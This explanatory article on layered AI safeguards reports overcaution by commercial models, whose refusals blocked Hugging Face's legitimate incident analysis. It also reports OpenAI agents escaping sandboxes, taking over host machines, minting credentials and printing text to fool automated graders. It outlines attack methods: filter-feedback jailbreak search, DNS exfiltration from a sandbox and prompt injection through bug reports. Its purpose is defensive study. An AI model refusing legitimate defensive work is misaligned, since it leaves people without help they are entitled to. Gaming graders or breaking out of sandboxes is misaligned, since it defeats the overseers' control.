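This experiment comes close to measuring whether a defender can react before an attack succeeds. The router typically identified ARTEX in 20 to 27 seconds. ARTEX's attacks still worked in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but only against the copy. The vulnerable code was still in place, but the router reacted in time to protect the real application. In two runs, attack traffic reached the real application before the router reacted, though it did no damage.

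Roh and colleagues didn't compare the copy with simply blocking the same visitors, so it may add little. Their attackers also kept one identity throughout, and a new identity would restart the detection. Attackers can also learn to spot decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave AI attackers techniques for recognising fake systems, and Roh and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such instructions can make agents good at it. These techniques are more help than the vague warning in the human experiment.

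### What an account ban takes away

Chatbot developers can watch for repeated refusals and ban the accounts that trigger them. Suppose each blocked request in the three-filter example has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked each request has about a 13% chance of getting past all three before losing the account. Without that feedback, the chance is about one in 10,000.

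But a ban removes only the account, and the attacker keeps everything they learned while using it. The attacker with feedback can expect 297 blocked requests, and therefore about three bans, but can resume from a new account each time. Knowing which wording gets past a filter stays useful until the developer changes the filter.

Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get and the attack needs many attempts. Davies and colleagues' search took 660,000 attempts and cost $330. Even if Anthropic's classifier had flagged only a tenth of those attempts, a 1% chance of a ban per flag would have led to about 660 bans. Replacing that many accounts would probably have cost far more than the search.

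A developer can also treat a suspicious account more strictly without closing it, as OpenAI does with its additional checks. Failed attempts then make the attacker's next attempt less likely to succeed, even if the request is better worded.

An attacker who practises on a stolen or substitute filter avoids most of this. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack needed at most 40 tries per question. If each blocked request carries a 1% chance of a ban, the chance of a ban over 40 tries is no more than about one in three. An attack that works the first time produces no refusal at all. A successful intruder in a network often leaves a strange login or program that someone can find, but a filter that misses a harmful request handles it like any other. A later review of conversations might catch the request, but by then the attacker has the answer and the developer can't revoke it.

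### When safeguards slow the defender

AI can also help defenders work faster. Hugging Face first detected the July intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack and list the credentials involved, which took hours instead of the usual days. Defenders who get such a list sooner can revoke stolen credentials sooner, leaving the attacker less time to use them.

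Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands and code. It then turned to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and any credentials in it from leaving the company. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost to the refusals.

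Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting such a model before an incident, which is harder for a company without the hardware to run one. After the intrusion spread through its clusters over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An investigator's request can contain the same commands as an attacker's, so a filter that reads only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Relaxing the filter for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would also help attackers like the espionage group that posed as security testers.

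## How can layers be built so that breaking one gives little away?

For each layer, designers can ask what an attacker would gain by breaking it and which other layer it would help them get past. With a chatbot, the attacker mostly gains information, and making refusals look alike reveals less of it. With an AI agent, the attacker usually gains a credential or a network connection, which engineers can make less useful in several ways.

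### An agent with four layers

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent runs code in a sandbox with no direct internet access and installs software from a shared package server. A secrets store, a service that keeps passwords and keys, supplies the credentials for the company's code repositories and databases. A monitor reads a log of the agent's actions and stops the run if something looks wrong.

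The company has made some choices for convenience. All the sandboxes use the same login for the package server, as many of OpenAI's did until July 2026. Each sandbox holds a copy of a permanent key that opens the whole secrets store. The servers share an administrator password, and each keeps a copy of it. The sandbox itself writes the log that the monitor reads.

| If this layer fell | The attacker would hold | It would work on |
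|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The package-server login, the key to the secrets store and control of the log | Package server, secrets store, monitor |
| Package server | A route to the internet, the administrator password and control of the software that sandboxes install | Every other layer |
| Secrets store | Every stored credential and the administrator password | Every other layer, plus the repositories and databases |
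| Monitor | The administrator password | Every other layer |

An attacker who takes over the sandbox can get at everything else without defeating another safeguard.

### Redesigning it step by step

The company starts with least privilege. To fix a bug, the agent needs to download packages and change the code in one repository. It doesn't need to upload packages or read the customer database, so its logins no longer allow either. Someone must now work out in advance what each task needs, and if they allow too little access, the agent gets stuck halfway.

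Least privilege also depends on the software that enforces it. According to the timeline in OpenAI's incident report, the login that its sandboxes shared was read-only, but a flaw in the package server let agents exchange it for an administrator's login.

The next step is network segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and blocking most connections between them. The company splits the package server into two machines. One fetches packages from the internet, checks them and signs them. The other sits near the sandboxes, holds the approved copies and can't open connections of its own. An attacker who takes over the second machine can't use it to reach the internet, and the sandboxes reject any package that no longer matches its signature. The company also blocks connections between sandboxes. However, researchers must wait for any package that hasn't been approved yet.

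It is easy to leave a gap in a sandbox. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the security company Check Point examined the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed lookups in the domain name system, which turns website names into addresses. A program could send information out by hiding it in the names it looked up, and could also receive commands through these lookups. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

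The company then takes the permanent key out of the sandbox. A small service outside the sandbox, called a broker, checks which task the agent is doing and issues a credential for one repository. The credential works only from that agent's sandbox and expires after 15 minutes. By contrast, OpenAI's agents got the package server to issue access tokens that lasted a year.

Expiry does little to stop a fast attacker. Suppose someone steals the credential at a random point in its 15 minutes. If they need 30 minutes on average to use it, with times that vary as in the earlier race between attacker and defender, they succeed before it expires about 21% of the time. If they need one minute on average, they succeed 93% of the time. Limiting the credential to one repository and one sandbox probably matters more against AI attackers. An attacker who still controls the sandbox can also request a new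 credential, so the broker has to stop issuing them when the task ends or the monitor raises an alarm. If the broker breaks down, all the agents stop working.

Short-lived credentials don't help if an attacker can make new ones, as agents did with OpenAI's stolen signing key. The company therefore keeps the broker's signing key in a separate device that signs credentials but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the broker can get credentials signed while they control it, but can't take the key and use it after they lose control.

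The package server, secrets store and monitor also have different administrators, with separate accounts and passwords. A stolen administrator password then opens only one of them instead of all three. This takes more staff, and repairs involving more than one system take longer. A start-up with one systems engineer can't assign different administrators, but it can still use separate accounts and passwords.

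Finally, the company stops relying on the sandbox to write the log. The machine that hosts the sandbox records the agent's commands, and the network gateway records its connections. Both send copies to storage where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. OpenAI's agents twice took over machines hosting their sandboxes. An agent that did so here could falsify the record of its later commands, but not the gateway's record. The monitor can stop a run but can't log in to anything, so an attacker who breaks it can keep the company from seeing what the agent is doing but doesn't gain access to another layer. Full records take up storage and may contain private data, and someone has to follow up the false alarms.

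Text in an accurate log can still fool a language model monitoring it. OpenAI found that some agents had printed text meant to trick automated graders. Pairing the model with fixed rules helps, since persuasive text can't change how those rules are applied.

Even with these protections, an attacker who takes over the sandbox can still change the code in one repository and hope that somebody merges the change. The company can't remove that access, because the agent needs it to fix bugs. An attacker may also be able to use it without breaking the sandbox, by hiding instructions in a bug report that the agent reads.

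### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Several research groups have designed agents in which text from outside can't decide what the agent does, even if it fools a model. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, does this by dividing the work, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
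2. A second model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, and returns only the values that the plan calls for, such as an email address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these against a set of rules before each action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and email him the time of a meeting. A hostile message in the channel might make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't make the agent delete files, because the plan contains no such step. A rule against emailing addresses found in untrusted messages would stop the misdirected email, but it would also stop the agent from using Bob's real address.

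CaMeL's planner never sees what the second model returns, unlike the acting model in the two-model design that Darapaneni and colleagues described.

In *ToolFence* (2026), Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against CaMeL. But without an attack, CaMeL completed 43.1% of the tasks, compared with 66.3% for the unprotected agent, and in a timed subset it took about 13 times as long.

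*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner adapt as it works. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and stores untrusted data in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs to know what an email says, a separate model can read it and answer a narrow question, such as whether the sender wants a meeting, with only a yes or a no. A hostile email can cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The researchers found that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need such restricted answers, and they left the restriction out of their tests.

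Their results with GPT-4o show what the rules cost:

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Rules only | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. But average completion across the four areas fell from 84% with no protection to 50% with FIDES. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the kind of behaviour the rules are meant to prevent.

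*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each task separately. A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, down to details such as whom the agent may message, and an ordinary program enforces the list. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, and a logic-solving program checks whether each change adds any permissions. Changes that add permissions need approval, and all others take effect at once. A hostile email that fools the model therefore produces only a request for more permissions.

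Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and on both the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Those tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every request for more rights, so the figures don't include any benefit from the approval step. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, which might be few enough for people to keep reading them properly.

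### When the plan has to change

Most of AgentDojo's tasks suit these designs because the agent can plan the steps in advance. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The paper introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change and also include useful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first.

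An unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models tested, and Progent completed between 3% and 25%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is weak evidence that it can protect a working agent, since it completed no tasks. The researchers had told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so systems that rely on a person's approval might do better in practice.

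Newer designs try to recover some of the lost work. ToolFence checks where the details of an action came from. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, ToolFence allows a payment to the account named in that file, but not a payment of the same amount to an account named in another message. When a task needs a permission that the plan left out, a separate model reviews the request. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attacks succeeded against ToolFence, and it completed 64.3% of the tasks, two percentage points below the unprotected agent. The timed runs took 1.63 times as long.

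ToolFence did worse when attackers spread their instructions over several records that the agent would read in turn. These attacks succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 76% without protection. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so that the reviewing model approves more than it should. The reviewing model lets ToolFence finish more tasks, but it also gives attackers another component to fool.

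CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's design and also checks the plan before the agent acts. For example, a company may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the checker rejects it and shows the planner which sequence of steps breaks the rule, so the planner can try again. The checker can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

Agents that navigate websites by clicking are harder to protect this way because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

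An attacker couldn't add a step to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to a hostile site, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data, which are hard to apply to a mouse click because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

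### OpenAI's plan after July 2026

OpenAI's incident report includes a plan based on much the same reasoning as the redesign above. It assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine, and tries to make sure that this doesn't open a way to the rest. These are the main measures that bear on what a breach gives away:

| Measure | How the August 2026 report describes it |
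|---|---|
| Block high-risk work from the internet, including indirect routes through other services | In force, with an exception for a controlled cache of web pages |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the cluster | A requirement |
| Limit outbound connections across research clusters to approved destinations | Under way |
| Isolate, restrict or replace shared services such as the package server | Under way |
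| Monitor models' written reasoning wherever they have tools | Expanding |
| Add decoys and more sensors to detect intruders | Under way |
| Use OpenAI's own models to attack its defences regularly | Early assessments under way, tools in development |
| Build a tool that can halt evaluations across the company | In development |

The plan sets no completion dates. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of models with tools, which would complete the fifth measure. The August descriptions don't show how much of the network work remained, and that work matters most for the route the agents took.

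OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, on-call staff let the test continue. Pausing by default should help even if responders don't understand what the agents are doing.

OpenAI estimated that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI told reporters that the controls weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion, though it had shown how urgent they were. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, was still on hold. Many research workloads involving Astra or hacking were also on hold until they could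 meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI has since released Astra models, so at least some of that work has evidently resumed.

### Many layers or one strong one

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a capable enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, no collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a government that knows of unpublished software flaws, so the money may be better spent on one layer that would than on many that won't.

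Layers also make a system more complicated. OscarD points out that this makes the defence harder to reason about, and that its parts can interact in ways an attacker can exploit. The redesigned agent adds a broker, and a flaw in it could give an attacker credentials for every repository. OpenAI's package server, which was partly a protective measure, became the agents' main way out.

More layers can also dilute responsibility, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued about nuclear security. Guards may take less care if they know others are on duty. In the redesign, different people run the package server, the secrets store and the monitor, and each might assume that someone else is looking into a strange login.

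The main reply is that nobody knows how to build one layer strong enough to rely on. Another commenter on the post, zeshen, says that safety engineers add barriers because even a very good one won't be completely effective, and that this doesn't excuse making each one weaker. OscarD answers that developers still have to choose because money is limited, but concedes that strong arguments for a single layer are hard to find and may contain unnoticed mistakes.

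The disagreement depends on how much breaking one layer helps an attacker break the next, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer can build either one strong layer, expected to fail 1% of the time, or three weak ones that each fail 20% of the time. If the weak layers fail independently and breaking one reveals nothing useful about the others, an attacker gets through all three 0.8% of the time, which is slightly better than the strong layer. If breaking each layer instead lets the attacker past the next one 90% of the time, all three fail about 16% of the time, and the strong layer is much better.

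But the developer could be wrong about the strong layer. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in it lets every attacker through, its expected failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Adding a single weak layer behind it cuts that to 1.2%, as long as breaking the strong layer gives the attacker nothing that works on the weak one. If it gives them a credential that works on the weak layer 90% of the time, the rate falls only to 5.4%.

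## How should a whole stack be tested and its risk reported?

A developer choosing between one strong layer and several weak ones needs to know how often each layer fails once an attacker has broken the ones before it. Testing a single layer can't measure this, and testing the whole stack measures it very slowly. The quickest way is to start testers past a layer, as if they had already broken it, and give them whatever they would have found there.

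### What each kind of test measures

A layer test measures how often one safeguard fails when tested alone. It takes few resources and helps developers find flaws, but a safeguard can do well on ordinary examples and still be useless against an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that, given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, rated the harmful one as more suspicious 93% of the time. In their attacks, they found wording that the probe scored as harmless, and it blocked none of the resulting prompts.

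A layer that does badly alone may still catch actions that other layers miss. Yang tested a list of 50 banned patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions. For each group of three AI judges, the list still caught two or three of the actions that the group had failed to stop.

In a stack test, adaptive attackers try to break the assembled system. Their success rate is the layers' joint failure rate against attackers like them, and it includes the effect of any interaction between the layers. But if the outer layer works well, few attackers get far enough to test the inner ones.

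In an assumed-breach test, the attackers start behind one or more layers, with whatever access and information they would have gained by breaching them. The share who get past the next layer is its conditional failure rate, which is the figure used in the chain rule. Switching off the earlier layer isn't enough, because testers who remove a sandbox and attack the login from an empty machine won't find a credential that someone left in the sandbox.

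Yang's comparison of rules and AI judges was a partial test of a whole stack. It assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, but it didn't give the attacker anything gained from breaking one safeguard to use against the next.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers want to show that a layer's conditional failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The testers can claim 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%:

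n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials with no failures. If they allow one failure, they need 473 trials, and if they allow two, they need 628. They have to choose the number of trials in advance, because testers who keep going until the results look good will overstate the layer's strength. A layer with a true failure rate of 0.5%, comfortably within the limit, would still pass the 299-trial test only 22% of the time.

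The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test attackers resemble the real ones. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt aren't independent, so it is better to count a whole campaign by one attacker with a fixed budget as one trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes an automated attacker that works this way. It gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the safeguards block a request, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

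Stack tests alone can't show that joint failures are very rare. Showing that the joint failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a successful attack. If each trial takes 400 calls, that is 1.2 billion calls. Dung and Mai give the example of ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten, so all ten fail together one time in ten billion. Confirming that rate directly would take 30 billion trials.

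Layer-by-layer testing needs far fewer trials. If the first of three layers fails less than 1% of the time, and each of the others fails less than 1% of the time after the earlier breaches, the chance that all three fail is below one in a million. To be 95% confident of all three limits at once, testers can allow a one-in-60 chance of error for each. That takes 408 trials per layer without a failure, or 1,224 in total. The result holds only if testers start each later layer's trials with everything a real attacker would have gained from the earlier breaches, because the trials provide no assurance against an attacker who finds a credential the testers overlooked.

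### A test plan for three layers

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI agent could copy model weights out of the company. The agent works in a sandbox. The weights are on a server with its own login, and a gateway blocks large transfers out of the network. The testers replace the weights with a dummy file and use equally capable attackers in every test.

1. Engineers list everything that someone in control of the sandbox could read, use or change, and make a similar list for the server.
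2. Testers run 300 trials against each layer alone.
3. In another 300 trials, attackers start in control of the sandbox, with everything on its list, and try to log in to the server.
4. In another 300, attackers start logged in to the server, with everything on both lists, and try to get the dummy file past the gateway.
5. In a final 300, attackers start as ordinary agents in the sandbox and attempt the whole route.

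The results might look like this. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the rates that go into the chain rule:

| Layer | Failures when tested alone | Failures after the earlier breaches | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 12 of 300 (4%) | Same, as no layer comes before it | 2.1–6.9% |
| Server login | 3 of 300 (1%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15.6–25% |
| Gateway | 3 of 300 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 0.7–4.3% |

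Multiplying the standalone rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 250,000. Multiplying the assumed-breach rates gives 0.04 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.00016, or one in 6,250, which is 40 times higher. Using the low and high ends of the ranges instead gives about one in 44,000 and one in 1,350, respectively.

The plan also shows what to fix. The login's failure rate rises from 1% to 20% once attackers have the contents of the sandbox, so the engineers should find whatever on the sandbox's list helps attackers get past the login, remove it from the sandbox, and repeat the third step.

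Stack tests would take much longer to provide the same information. Only 4% of attackers get past the sandbox, so it would take about 7,500 trials to get 300 of them to the login and 37,500 to get 300 to the gateway. If the joint rate is one in 6,250, the 300 stack trials in the last step have about a 95% chance of producing no successes. They are still worth running because a success would suggest that the attacker had found a route the engineers hadn't thought of.

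The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Real attackers may overlook some of what the testers hand over, which would make the true rate lower. But attackers who can break out of a sandbox are probably more skilled than average, so testers should use their strongest attackers on the inner layers.

### What developers say about their layers

Leading developers endorse layering safeguards. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth when it discusses misuse, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. They also quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". This conclusion is a good reason to use several methods, but it doesn't show how often they fail together.

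Claims of independence are less common and tend to be goals or assumptions rather than measurements. OpenAI recommended "independent" controls after the July intrusion. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite practical guidance that recommends stacking defences because different ones probably make uncorrelated mistakes. They found no earlier work that had measured this for any pair of language-model safeguards.

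Anthropic's post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 calls classifiers "one piece in a broader set of safeguards" and lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as other layers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that security is "about the strength of the weakest link". This fits a company with several alternative ways in, because an attacker can choose the easiest. It would be too pessimistic for layers that an attacker must break one after another, unless breaking one gives the attacker the means to break the rest.

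The September 2026 system card reports several tests of Fable 5.1 and of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards:

| What the testers did | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent harmful requests in seven languages | The model without its production filters | 94.7% harmless responses, or 99.5% with the instructions used in Anthropic's own app |
| Set an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | Useful information on two dual-use queries |
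| Spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Asked for exploits of known Firefox flaws | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | 245 working exploits in 250 trials |

The first row is a layer test. The filters were off, but the requests didn't come from attackers who had learned to get past filters. The second and third rows are stack tests, and their results are encouraging. Still, with no successes on 100 harmful queries, the true success rate on queries like them could be as high as 3%. In four sessions of the 74-hour test, the testers got a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects such models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

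The last row measures how much an attacker could do if every safeguard failed. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable's classifiers consistently flagged the requests in the hacking tests and passed them to Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers catch the request. An attacker who gets past them reaches the model that wrote the 245 exploits.

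None of the card's tests of the hacking safeguards starts with one safeguard already broken. The automated attacker with 400 calls comes closest, because it receives some of the information that refusals reveal.

Anthropic has argued for assuming a breach but has not run an assumed-breach test. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that well-known jailbreaks could get past the trained refusals of most current models. Its case that the risk of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible" therefore relied heavily on the classifiers. It tested the classifiers by paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for a jailbreak that worked across eight biological questions. More than 100 of these hackers were active in an average month.

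Anthropic's roadmap reports that between April and September 2026, an automated system matched or beat the best human submission on all eight questions against three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans took weeks or months. A bounty in which people find nothing serious is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it once seemed. This speed should also make it much cheaper to run hundreds of assumed-breach trials.

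Lists of layers can also go out of date. In May 2025, Anthropic included powerful offline classifiers among its safeguards against weapons misuse. By February 2026 it had put less emphasis on them because their results hadn't been useful enough to act on. Anyone still counting them as a full layer would have overestimated how much protection the stack gave.

### One setting that removed two layers

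Even a careful report can leave out a route past the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let staff find flagged exchanges later.

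Tests of each layer on the public service could all have passed without revealing that logging didn't work on the contractor platform when blocking was off. An assumed-breach test of that platform would have started with blocking off, and a single harmful test request would then have exposed the failure.

Anthropic later used a model to search the exchanges, and staff read the most worrying ones that weren't from its own teams or deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report hadn't covered these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

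An overlooked route can add more risk than everything the developer measured. In the three-layer example, suppose one attacker in 1,000 knows a way to the weights that avoids all three layers. The overall chance of success rises from 0.00016 to about 0.00116, roughly seven times as high, even though every test result was correct.

### What a risk report should state

A report on the three-layer stack would need to include at least the following:

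| Item | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Order of the layers | Sandbox, server login, gateway |
| Gains assumed | Everything readable or usable in the sandbox, then everything on the server |
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether attackers know the design and learn which layer stopped them |
| Attacker's effort | The time and number of calls allowed in each trial |
| Versions tested | The exact version of every model, filter and set of rules |
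| Joint failure rate | One in 6,250, with a range from one in 44,000 to one in 1,350 |
| Effect of the gains | One in 250,000 if the breaches yielded nothing and the layers were independent |
| Routes not tested | For example, staff accounts, contractors and backups |

The report should list the assumed gains on a separate line because they affect the result more than anything else in this example. A reader who thinks the testers handed over too much or too little can then see how much the result might change.

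A test can easily use the wrong version of a model. In 50 of 112 batches sent to one AI judge, Yang received answers from a different model version than the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered.

The developer should also report how many attempts it expects. Even a joint failure rate of one in 6,250 gives about a 15% chance of at least one success over 1,000 independent attempts.

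### Publishing without helping attackers

A document that lists the layers in order, and what each would reveal to an attacker, is almost a plan of attack. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". The concern is reasonable, since attackers who learn only which filter stopped them can succeed in far fewer attempts.

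Developers could publish a summary and give the full report to independent auditors. The summary could include the number of trials and the range of joint failure rates, which are of little use to an attacker, but omit details that would help one greatly, such as the location of a credential. The auditors would check that the testers had handed over the right gains and that the summary was accurate. Developers can also fix the worst weaknesses before publishing anything.

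Outside reviewers are willing to disagree with a developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a different part of Anthropic's February report, on AI systems doing AI research. It concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Readers can learn from that verdict without seeing any details of the safeguards.

Auditing of this kind is still limited. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but as of August 2026 it hadn't done so, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies.

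Developers may also redact too much. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the August report. The model wrote that Anthropic had removed an entire incident, one of the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have safely published a more abstract description. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

Auditors who hold full reports would also become targets, much as Mercor's work for AI developers gave attackers a reason to want its data. Auditors could avoid holding a copy by reading the report at the developer's offices, as the outside investigators of the July intrusion did with OpenAI's records.
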